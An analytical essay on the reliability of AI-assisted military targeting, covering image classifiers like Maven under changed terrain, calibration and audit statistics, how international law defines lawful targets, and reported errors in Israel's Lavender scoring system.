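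*The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 per cent success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This resembles Shaya's result on new scenes, where the background also no longer matched the training pictures. The review does not define "success", so the figures may be the share of people the models found or the share of their reports that were right.

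In Ukraine, Maven had to deal with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A missing turret changes how a tank looks, and it also makes the correct label uncertain, because a burnt-out tank is no longer worth a missile. Long after Maven arrived there, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, or 1,000 over an area ten kilometres by ten.

Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 show the same dependence on conditions. The software's 60 per cent accuracy, which soldiers beat in the comparison, was an overall figure. Air Force Times reports that accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, so it must have been above 60 per cent in clear conditions. A commander who relies on the overall figure to plan a strike in fog will expect at least twice the accuracy the software can deliver.

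Unlike snow, camouflage is something an enemy chooses, and the enemy will choose whatever the software handles worst. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He gave no counts and said nothing about false alarms, so this is only a practitioner's estimate. But his company builds semi-autonomous drones and has little reason to understate what they can do. He thought automatic targeting was effective in large offensives, where targets are not hidden.

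Even a formal trial is good evidence of reliability only in the conditions it tested. In 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, a state body for defence technology, tested modules that steer a drone into a moving vehicle. According to РБК-Украина's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from more than 500 metres away and hit the vehicle without a pilot. A company passed if it succeeded in two of three attempts, and six of the seven companies did. A module that hits 60 per cent of the time would pass this test about 65 per cent of the time, so a pass is weak evidence of a high hit rate even in the tested scenario. It is almost no evidence of how well the module would hit hidden or stationary vehicles.

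### A worked example of calibration

The Air Force program was badly calibrated as well as inaccurate. To check calibration, a tester groups a system's detections by score and counts how many in each group are right. Here are invented results for one system in its test conditions and after a move to new terrain:

| Score | Test: detections | Test: right | Field: detections | Field: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
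| 0.9 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 150 | 60 (40%) |
| 0.6 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| All | 200 (average score 0.75) | 150 (75%) | 200 (average score 0.825) | 70 (35%) |

The system's confidence scores match its accuracy in the test, but in the field the average score rises while accuracy falls by more than half, leaving average confidence 47.5 percentage points above accuracy. Even an officer who acts only on detections that score 0.9 will be wrong 90 times out of 150.

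The field scores still contain some information, since detections at 0.9 are right twice as often as those at 0.6. An engineer who had the last column could correct the scores by displaying 0.4 in place of 0.9 and 0.2 in place of 0.6, without changing the model. This would not make the system better at finding tanks, because calibration only makes each score match how often detections with that score are right. A system that gave every detection here a score of 0.35 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

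### Why a shift is hard to notice in use

Errors are hard to measure in the field because the correct answers are scarce. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, explain why this is so for radar. Targets do not cooperate, nobody knows when or where they will appear, and labelling an echo requires manual checks or comparison with other sources, often long afterwards. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to estimate errors from unlabelled data.

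The simplest way to estimate the error rate is to average the system's confidence. For the invented system above, this gives an estimate of 17.5 per cent when the true rate is 65 per cent. Zang and colleagues show that such estimates tend to be too optimistic under distribution shift, because detectors often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Another method is to train a second detector and count how often the two disagree, but this misses every mistake that both make.

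Zang and colleagues propose comparing the overall spread of a detector's outputs with the share of targets in its training data, and treating a large difference as a sign of trouble. This worked better than earlier methods on a public set of measured radar data. But the method will probably struggle when the share of targets really changes, so that even a perfect detector would appear to have got worse if it moved from the armoured front to the market town.

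An engineer can't work out from the footage and the software's output alone how many targets the software has missed, whichever method they use. Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles and the software marks 280 of them as military trucks, of which 80 are military trucks. If the software has missed another 20, it has found 80 per cent of them. If a further 100 unmarked shapes under the trees are also military trucks, it has found only 40 per cent. The footage, the scores and the number of reports are identical in both cases, and more footage of the same kind won't help.

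Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study systems that answer with a set of possible labels, such as "truck or bus". The set must include the right label a given share of the time for every type of object. To do this without needlessly long lists, the system needs a suitable threshold for each type. They prove that old labelled data and unlimited unlabelled field data cannot in general determine those thresholds, because two versions of the facts can fit everything the engineer observes and still require different thresholds. Zang and colleagues make the corresponding point that, without further assumptions, unlabelled data and a detector's outputs generally do not determine how well the detector is performing.

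The condition "without further assumptions" is important, because the unlabelled data are enough if the engineer knows that only the share of targets has changed. If π is the new share of military trucks, and the system marks 80 per cent of those and 2 per cent of everything else, then it marks a share of 0.80π + 0.02(1 − π) of all vehicles. It marked 280 of 10,000, or 2.8 per cent, so π is about 1 per cent, which points to the first version of the facts. But this calculation assumes that the system still finds 80 per cent of military trucks, which is what the engineer wanted to know.

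A labelled audit avoids the assumption. Inspectors take a random sample of field images, establish what they show, and count the system's errors. If the true error rate is near 40 per cent, 100 labels give it to within about ten points and 400 labels to within about five, so halving the margin takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues find the same relation for their thresholds, with modestly more labels needed as the number of target types grows. By their formula, a system with ten types needs at least 57 labelled examples of each before the audit can set any useful threshold (for sets that include the right answer 90 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence overall). If one of those types makes up one vehicle in a hundred, inspectors would have to examine about 5,700 randomly chosen vehicles to find 57 examples.

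Pfaff writes that operators can, at least in principle, verify what a classifier reports and retrain it if it is wrong. A strike is a poor way to verify a report because it tests only objects that somebody decided to hit, so it reveals nothing about the trucks the software missed, and it may destroy the evidence. Someone must also be able to link the result to the software's output. When Airwars asked about one deadly strike for *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether it had relied on AI. If that is so, nobody can use that strike's outcome to correct the model.

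### Proposed remedies

Supporters of the software reply that a shift matters less if engineers can retrain quickly. Engineers retrained Maven overnight on Russian tanks, for example. But fast retraining depends on having labelled images, and according to the review of Manson's book, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled ones. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence was preparing that year to train models for drones on half a million hours of footage from Ukraine. The footage should help a great deal in Ukraine, but it doesn't include Philippine jungle.

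An opponent can also make a retrained model outdated. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes Russian efforts to change how military vehicles look to drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, said that a person can easily see through the disguise, whereas a classifier would need thousands of new images, after which the Russians could change the appearance again. Developers might instead teach a model to accept unfamiliar-looking vehicles, but Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, pointed out that nobody wants a model trained on military buses to classify school buses as military too.

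Few images exist of some targets. The Defense One article notes that developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but military developers cannot do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles. Many researchers therefore generate artificial images. One public set of simulated radar images used computer models of the exact vehicles that the MSTAR radar had recorded. These were very favourable conditions, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* warns that an operational user is unlikely to have them.

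Extra sensors help when they fail in different conditions, as radar and cameras do. But each added sensor must be tested in its own range of conditions, and in the Air Force test, the switch to a second sensor was part of what went wrong. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a Finnish doctoral dissertation by a former naval officer, includes a study of sonar images in which the model failed because the sensor data were poor. Vasankari concludes that the main constraint on military AI is data, more than algorithms.

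Larger models trained on more varied data might learn what a vehicle looks like instead of what usually surrounds it. The evidence from radar is discouraging so far. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, against a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored four to six points higher, so it had learned more from the ground. In new scenes it scored 16.8 per cent against the other network's 22.8. (The benchmark's official results put the two in the opposite order, but both score below 20 per cent.) In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) evened out one of the background's main cues and likewise found that models with many parameters still overfitted the background. But SARATR-X is only one model, trained in one way, and it is small by the standards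 of current general-purpose AI. The same controls could show whether the largest vision models do better on new terrain, which is still unknown.

The remaining proposal is that a system should decline to answer when it is uncertain. It could do so whenever its confidence score is low, but a system that is 90 per cent confident and 25 per cent accurate would seldom decline. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but on images of ten other types only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9 per cent of the test images of those ten types, compared with 22 per cent when it had been trained on no images at the test angle. It mistook nearly nine in ten of them for one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. It was right 69 per cent of the time on those 30 types, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

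He therefore suggests a rule that doesn't use the network's confidence. The image file always records the radar's angle, so software can compare it with the angles in the reference library for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst when the difference is large. This is easy to add and doesn't require a better network. The same approach wouldn't work for concealment, because no file records how well a vehicle is hidden.

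Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) describe a more general method in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*. They use a small labelled sample from the new environment to train a second, simpler model to predict where the original one will be wrong. When an error is likely, the system returns several possible labels instead of one. They argue that this can make better use of a few new labels than retraining the whole model. They also show that their basic guarantee can mean little because it is an average. For example, a system that is always right about the nine vehicles in ten that look familiar, and always wrong about the tenth, meets a 90 per cent target. Their method is designed to return more labels in cases like the tenth vehicle, but training it still requires someone to find out what the vehicles in the sample really were.

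## The view that combatant status cannot be read from data

People who hold this view think that software cannot determine from images and records whether a person was a lawful target. That depends on the person's role, what they were doing at the time and how the law applies to those facts, so it is harder to establish than what a vehicle was. Software can recognise a rifle, but the rifle may belong to a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep, and a fighter who has just surrendered is no longer a lawful target.

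Human Rights Watch objects that suspicion scores, such as those reportedly produced by a system called Lavender, rest on assumptions drawn from patterns that an algorithm finds in surveillance data, not from the law of war. Repeatedly changing phones or addresses might raise someone's score, for example, but civilians in a war zone often have to change both. Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, makes a similar point about face recognition in Articles of War's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. She writes that the software can establish who a man is, but not whether he is a civilian or has stopped fighting.

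Both arguments depend on rules that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has tried to make precise. Its main guidance on these rules, from 2009, concerns people's judgements about other people. According to Human Rights Watch, the ICRC has since warned that relying too much on AI could lead to error-prone decisions and breaches of the law.

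### Who is a lawful target

The law of war requires each side to distinguish civilians from military targets and to attack only military targets. In a war between states, a civilian is anyone who is neither a member of the armed forces nor part of a *levée en masse* (inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader). Apart from medical and religious staff, soldiers are lawful targets at any time, whatever their job. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) gives the examples of soldiers sleeping or queuing for a meal.

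In a war between uniformed armies, a soldier's status is therefore fairly easy to see. The manual cites a card that American troops carried in Iraq in 2003, with instructions to shoot an unarmed enemy soldier who "does nothing but stare at you". A classifier could in principle learn to recognise that soldier's uniform. The third view is more persuasive when applied to armed groups whose members wear no uniform and live among civilians.

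For those conflicts, the ICRC recognises two ways a person can lose protection from attack, according to *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), an article by a US Marine Corps lawyer. A civilian loses protection temporarily by taking a direct part in hostilities, and someone stops being a civilian by taking on a continuous combat role in an armed group.

Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, sets out the ICRC's position on both. A civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only through a specific act that meets all of these criteria:

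- **Threshold of harm**: the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- **Direct causation**: the act is likely to cause that harm in a single causal step, either alone or as an integral part of a coordinated military operation.
- **Belligerent nexus**: the purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

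The criteria can lead to different conclusions about scenes that look alike. A drone might record identical crowds when refugees fill a road and when civilians block it so that insurgents can escape. Both crowds may delay an army equally, but only the people helping the insurgents take a direct part in hostilities, because the refugees' act isn't designed to help either side. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part, but one who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port does not. An enemy may still attack the truck on its way to the port, but must count the driver's probable death as harm to a civilian.

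A civilian loses protection while preparing for a specific hostile act, travelling to it, carrying it out and returning, and regains it afterwards, a pattern lawyers call the "revolving door". Melzer writes that even repeated participation does not allow a reliable prediction of what a civilian will do next. A high score from any system that rates people on their past behaviour may therefore correctly describe what a man did last month without showing that he is a lawful target today.

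The revolving door does not apply to members of an organised armed group. They are lawful targets even at home, for as long as they have what the ICRC calls a continuous combat function, a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped for such a role can count as a member before his first attack. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians unless they also fight. People who buy, make or smuggle weapons also remain civilians, unless this work is part of a specific operation. Melzer rules out deciding membership by "abstract affiliation, family ties, or other criteria prone to error, arbitrariness or abuse". This is a serious objection to attacking someone solely because of his social connections, though they could still be evidence of his role.

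Finally, anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight) has protection, whatever their rank. This covers fighters who have surrendered, have been captured, or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. A fighter can become *hors de combat* in seconds, and phone records from the previous month can't show that change.

### The rules on doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as schools, houses and places of worship. If there is doubt whether one of them is making an effective contribution to military action, an attacker must presume that it is not. Melzer applies the same approach to direct participation in hostilities, so an attacker who is unsure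 whether a civilian's conduct qualifies must presume that it does not.

It is less clear how much doubt rules out an attack. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the military law scholars Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts compare how states read the rule. Britain applies it only to "substantial doubt". In its manual, Norway weighs the degree of doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of holding back. The United States never joined the treaty, and until July 2023 it denied in its manual that any presumption of civilian status existed. Under the revised manual, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

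Nasu and Watts think the revision goes too far, because it makes the presumption a starting point for every decision, whereas the treaty's rules apply only in cases of doubt. They also consider it unsettled whether the presumption binds states that have not joined the treaty. But an attacker may not treat an unidentified person as a fighter by default under any of these readings.

Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population presumes that everyone is a possible military target. This overstates what scoring alone does, because an army could score everyone and still treat each person as a civilian until it had independent evidence about them. The objection is much stronger if officers attack on the basis of the score, because the score then replaces the evidence that should be required to overcome the presumption of civilian status.

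### How the answer changes with the definition

The United States defines membership more widely than the ICRC. Under its manual, people who are "formally or functionally" part of an armed group are lawful targets at any time. An oath or a membership list may show formal membership. Where such evidence is missing, other signs can count, such as entering safehouses closed to outsiders, using the group's secret routes or travelling with its members in remote places. Someone can also be a functional member if their work resembles a combat, combat support or combat service support role in a state's army. The reasoning is that a group can order any of its members to fight at any time.

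Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group in the DoD Law of War Manual* criticises both definitions. Under the ICRC's definition, someone who makes roadside bombs for a group remains a civilian unless the bombs are for a specific operation or he also takes part in the fighting. A soldier who does supply work for a state's army, by contrast, can be targeted even when in bed. The American definition corrects this imbalance but may go too far. Several of its signs of membership come from court cases about detention at Guantánamo Bay, and the power to detain is often wider than the power to kill. Many armed groups also govern territory, and the people who live there may have little choice but to use the group's buildings and roads.

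The difference matters for software because phones record well where people go and who they are with, so a system could detect many of the American signs of membership. It would have much more trouble detecting a continuous combat function, which depends on what a person does for the group and why. Signs of membership are still only evidence, since reliably detecting visits to a safehouse does not establish that every visitor is a member.

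The table uses the example of a driver employed by the civil administration of an armed group that governs a city. It shows how his status depends on his work and on the definition used. The last column applies a looser test, under which anyone who works for the group is a target. Neither the ICRC nor the United States accepts this test.

| What he does | ICRC guidance | US manual | Works for the group |
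|---|---|---|---|
| Drives clerks to their offices | Civilian | Probably a civilian, though his routes and passengers might count as signs of membership | Target |
| Drives food and fuel to the fighters every week | Civilian | Probably a member, so a target at any time | Target |
| Drives ammunition to a firing position once | Target during the operation, including the drive back | Target, at least during the operation | Target |

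The two serious definitions differ on the man's weekly supply run. Under the ICRC's approach, bringing food to fighters contributes only indirectly to the harm they do, while the American approach treats supply as a normal part of military service. So two lawyers who knew everything about him could still disagree on whether an enemy may kill him while he sleeps.

Police officers employed by the same administration present a similar problem. Melzer writes that when civil authorities use armed force to stop looting or riots, they are generally not taking part in hostilities. But if a party to the conflict incorporates a police unit into its armed forces, the officers are no longer civilians. Andersin cites reports that the Israeli military broadened its definition of a "Hamas operative" in Gaza to include police and civil defence workers. If those reports are right, the new definition made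 targets of some people whose conduct had not changed.

The definition of a combatant can change a system's measured precision more than any improvement to the model. Suppose the administration employs 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 have a continuous combat function, 1,500 supply or otherwise support the fighters, and 6,500 are clerks, teachers and ordinary police. A system lists all 10,000 employees, and nobody else, as combatants. Its precision is 20 per cent under the ICRC's definition, 35 per cent if all the support workers count, and 100 per cent if working for the group is enough. A developer and a critic could therefore report error rates of zero and 80 per cent for the same list without either miscounting.

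### The minimum error

Even with an agreed definition, some mistakes may be unavoidable. If the data on two men are identical but only one is a fighter, a model must classify both the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Let x be everything the system knows about a person, and let η(x) be the share of people with that data who are fighters. If the model marks all of them, it is wrong about a share 1 − η(x). If it marks none of them, it is wrong about a share η(x). The best it can do is choose the smaller error. Over the whole population, where p(x) is the share of people with data x, the minimum error is

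E = Σ p(x) · min(η(x), 1 − η(x)).

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. Here is an invented city of 10,000 adults, 400 of whom are fighters. The system's data can distinguish only three kinds of people:

| What the data show | People | Fighters | Others | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often at the group's bases and in regular contact with a commander | 200 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
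| Some contact with fighters and frequent changes of phone | 800 | 160 | 640 | 20% |
| Neither | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 | 1% |

With this data, no model can make fewer mistakes than one that marks only the 200 people who are often at the bases. That model wrongly marks 50 people and misses 250 fighters, which makes 300 mistakes, or 3 per cent of the population. More training examples would give a more exact estimate of the share of those often at the bases who are fighters, but that share would still be 75 per cent.

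The model is therefore 97 per cent accurate, but one in four of the people it marks is not a fighter, and it finds only 37.5 per cent of the fighters. An army that wants to find more of them can also mark the 800 people with some contact. It will then find 310 of the 400 fighters but wrongly mark 690 other people, more than two for every fighter it finds.

The best rule also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly marking one civilian is as bad as missing c fighters, the model should mark a person only when the chance that he is a fighter exceeds c/(c + 1). With c = 9, the cutoff is 90 per cent, and the model should mark nobody in this city. Treaties do not set a value for c, but an army that marks everyone whose chance of being a fighter is above 50 per cent treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

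New information can lower the minimum error. Suppose intercepted messages show that 120 of the 200 people at the bases receive combat orders. Of those 120, 114 are fighters, as are 36 of the other 80. Marking only those who receive orders raises precision sharply, to 95 per cent, but the fewest possible mistakes in the city fall only from 300 to 292, and the model now finds just 28.5 per cent of the fighters.

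The statistical argument is therefore weaker than the claim that status cannot be read from data at all. It shows that a given set of data limits how accurate a system can be, but not where that limit lies for any real system. The existence of a minimum error does not prove the software engineer Paul Biggar's claims in *AI warfare ‘fuelling civilian deaths in Gaza’* (2024) that Lavender "cannot learn who militants are" and that there is no reason to believe it ever works. In the invented city, someone who is often at the bases is almost 19 times as likely to be a fighter as a randomly chosen adult, so the data are informative even though a quarter of the people often at the bases are not fighters.

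More data can help when a fact is missing, such as whether a man receives orders. It cannot settle the status of a driver who brings fighters food every week, because the disagreement is about how the law classifies him.

### Replies to the third view

Many supporters of recognition software would accept limiting it to objects such as tanks. That limit would answer most of the objection, since a tank in enemy service is a military target whoever is driving it. The crew may be trying to surrender, but people can check for that before they fire.

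The reply does not cover every object, because the status of a house or a school depends on how people are using it, which may not be visible from above. Human Rights Watch describes another Israeli system, the Gospel, which produces lists of structures to attack. According to media reports, these include the family homes of suspected militants. The output of such a system still depends on a judgement about a person, even though it lists only buildings.

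Another reply, which is correct, is that human analysts face the same ambiguity. The minimum error applies to anyone who has only the same data. The Kabul strike cell, for example, mistook an aid worker for an attacker. Melzer acknowledges that the informal and secretive structure of most armed groups makes their fighters particularly hard to tell apart from their civilian supporters.

But analysts can go beyond the data in the file. They can wait, question a source or ask for another kind of surveillance, any of which may separate people who looked the same in the original data. Software could be designed to request more information too. An analyst who investigates a tip also starts with someone there is already some reason to suspect, while software that scores everyone in the invented city starts with a much lower base rate, 4 fighters in every 100 people.

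Military lawyers also point out that the law does not require certainty. Melzer writes that an attacker must take all feasible precautions to verify a target, meaning those practically possible in the circumstances. The standard is lower than in a criminal trial and depends on the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would cause. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, no authority or scholar claims that the slightest doubt rules out an attack. When the Department of Defense announced its revised manual in 2023, it said that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of what they knew.

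This is a good answer to anyone who would reject a system merely because it sometimes makes mistakes, but it does less to justify strikes based on a list of scores. Soldiers under fire may have seconds to decide and little to go on except the behavior of the people in front of them. But an army that plans to kill a man at home because of his role in a group can usually choose when to attack, and Just Security argues that this should normally leave enough time to verify his status. If another check is feasible, the army has to make it, even if his score is high.

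### The parallel in policing

A correct face match has a similar limit, because it establishes identity, not guilt. If police match a suspect to a still from a shop's camera, they have evidence that he was in the shop, but they still need to show that he stole something. In live facial recognition, the judgement about a person comes before the match, when someone decides to put him on the watchlist. A perfect matcher will find a man who is on the list by mistake as reliably as one wanted for murder.

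Police can sometimes rely on a court for that judgement. If a court has issued a warrant for a man's arrest, an officer who stops him only needs to confirm that he is the man named and that the warrant is still in force. A later trial can decide whether he is guilty, and the police can release him if they have arrested the wrong person. An army that strikes a man on its own target list has no such chance to correct a mistake about his status.

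## Whether training labels say what they are taken to say

The training label "militant", like a watchlist entry, is a judgement someone made before the software ran. The harm a wrong label does depends on where it came from and whether the test labels contain the same mistake.

### Where labels come from

To label drone video, an annotator draws a box around each vehicle in a frame and picks its category from a list. Annotators sometimes box a shadow, call a truck a bus or overlook a vehicle under trees. When the software finds a truck that the annotator overlooked, the tester counts a false positive. A test that used the analysts' labels as ground truth would have counted Maven's detection of the man in the bushes in Somalia as a false positive, because no analyst had seen him.

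Errors of this kind are fairly easy to correct. A second annotator can label the same frames without seeing the first one's boxes, and a supervisor can review the disagreements. The annotator and the soldier who later reads the label also mean much the same thing by "truck".

Labels for people usually come from files. An analyst records that a man belongs to an armed group, perhaps on the strength of an informant, an intercepted call or a list of employees. Years later, engineers need examples of militants and copy his name out of the file. The analyst may only have been deciding whose calls to record, for which a loose standard was good enough, but the copied label carries no trace of that purpose. Nor does it show how sure the analyst was, or whether anyone has checked the entry since. (The file on the school site in Minab was years out of date.)

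### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a system sorts people into two classes, militant and civilian. Let a be its true accuracy, and let e be the share of test labels that are wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the system's answer matches the label in two situations. Either both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − e), or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)e. With only two classes, two wrong answers about the same person must agree. So

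measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

A system that is 90 per cent accurate scores 82 per cent (0.81 + 0.01) when 10 per cent of the test labels are wrong. A perfect system would score 90 per cent. Wrong labels also make systems look more alike, because they multiply the gap between any two scores by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. An engineer who knows e can recover the true accuracy by calculating (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e), which here gives 0.72/0.8, or 90 per cent.

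The correction works only if the mistakes are independent. Take 100 people, and suppose that the system is wrong about 10 of them and the labels are also wrong about 10. The score then depends on how many people are in both groups:

| People about whom both are wrong | Score against the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 90% |
| 1 (the average if the mistakes are independent) | 82% | 90% |
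| 5 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% |

In the last row, the system has learned exactly the mistakes in the test labels, so it scores 100 per cent even though it is wrong about one person in ten.

How much a model repeats the errors in its labels depends largely on why the labels are wrong. If an annotator occasionally clicks the wrong category, nothing in the data predicts the errors, and with enough examples a model can still learn the right answer from the correctly labelled majority. But if an agency labels every civil defence worker a militant, the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn as readily as any other, since rescue workers may call the same ministry and travel to the same bombed streets. More training data from the same agency would only make the model learn the error more exactly.

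### How Lavender reportedly worked

The reports about Lavender describe an error of this second kind. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who were directly involved in AI targeting in Gaza. Fortune cautioned that their claims could not be verified, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

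According to the officers, the army had previously reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home even with civilians present. An officer first had to cross-check evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived and when he was there. The list had a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of the military wing a human target, whatever his rank. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said the army did not know who most of the junior members were, because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

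The Israeli army wanted Lavender to find junior operatives. The system used surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate people from 1 to 100. But if the known operatives it was trained on were mostly people important enough to track, they may have been poor examples of junior ones, because a local fighter may not use his phone the way a battalion commander does.

The investigation does not list Lavender's features. Its examples come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that, according to the magazine, the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200 wrote under a pen name. The book proposes a "target machine" with hundreds or thousands of features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People choose the features at first, and the machine later identifies its own. The book shows how its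 author thought such a system should work, but it does not mention Lavender, so it is only indirect evidence of how Lavender works.

A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included training data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. He objected that this made the software more likely to pick out civilians when the army ran it on the whole population. His point holds even if the ministry's employees were fair targets, because other civilians may have similar call patterns.

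Sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in similar ways to operatives. It also marked people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people whose phone had once belonged to one. Better training labels might have reduced the errors involving police and civil defence workers, but not those involving names and phones, which come from attaching the wrong records to a person.

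About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged it right about 90 per cent of them. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, only to make sure that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice. At that rate, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The army assumed that any woman on the list was an error because the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so the check would remove women but would miss any man marked by mistake, such as an ambulance driver.

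Once an officer had approved a name, other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the man and alerted the army when he entered his family's house. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. If the label was wrong, the strike could kill a family that had no connection with Hamas's military wing.

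The figure of 37,000 is the peak number of people marked, not the number attacked. B. said that the total kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". He said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings. At other times, he said, the army defined an operative more broadly, and the software's results began to include police and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble the known operatives less closely, whereas broadening the definition changes whom the system is meant to identify.

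The sources also differ on how long this lasted. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. That is hard to reconcile with the report that the army began adopting Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war. Another source said that, some weeks later, the tracking programs came to include all the tens of thousands of people Lavender had marked. These conflicts make it impossible to work out from the published account how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

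Some officers defended Lavender. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is the argument from human weakness again, and it is a serious one because several sources described a vengeful mood in the army. To support it, the army would need an error rate for targets that soldiers chose without Lavender, but the officers gave none.

### The military's reply

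The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants, and told +972 that its tools only assist officers and do not replace an analyst's independent check. It told the *Guardian* that Lavender, which it calls a database, is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and that its policy on who is a lawful target did not change during the war. UPI (2024) reports that a few days later the military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

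Footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, obtained by +972, provides evidence independent of the six officers. The speaker was the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, whom +972 identifies as "Col. Yoav". He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by comparing them with lists of known militants, then ranks the results and applies a threshold. He said the army had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, and that people make the final decisions.

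The lecture is hard to reconcile with the statement that the military uses no AI system to identify operatives or predict who is one. It is consistent with the claim that analysts make the decisions, and it is not evidence that they later stopped checking. The only public evidence that they stopped is the officers' accounts.

Even if the military's account is right, the labels may still be unreliable. A database that cross-references intelligence may show three files that list a man as an operative, when the label in all three came from the same informant. An analyst who consults only those files has not independently verified the label.

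### What the 10 per cent measured

The staff who checked Lavender looked only at people it had selected, so their 90 per cent figure is an estimate of precision and does not measure how many operatives Lavender missed. If 10 per cent of all 37,000 people selected were wrongly identified, there would be 3,700 wrong names. Those 3,700 would be only about 0.16 per cent of Gaza's other residents, so the same errors sound far less alarming when reported as a false positive rate.

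"Several hundred" is enough for a rough estimate. If the staff found exactly 10 per cent wrong, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are:

| People in the sample | Range for the error rate | Wrong names among 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 2,400 to 5,500 |
| 300 | 7.1% to 13.9% | 2,600 to 5,100 |
| 500 | 7.7% to 12.9% | 2,800 to 4,800 |

These ranges account only for random sampling error. They assume that the staff judged every case correctly and that the sample came from the same list as the 37,000, and both assumptions are doubtful.

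It is unclear what the staff counted as correct. The magazine writes that they tested whether Lavender had identified a person's "affiliation with Hamas", while B. said the other 10 per cent were not in the military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so many people were affiliated with it without being in its military wing. Suppose the staff checked 300 people and accepted 270, of whom 45 were police officers or ministry employees with no combat role. Precision would be 90 per cent under the staff's definition and 75 per cent under one that counts those 45 people as errors, and a larger sample would not close that gap.

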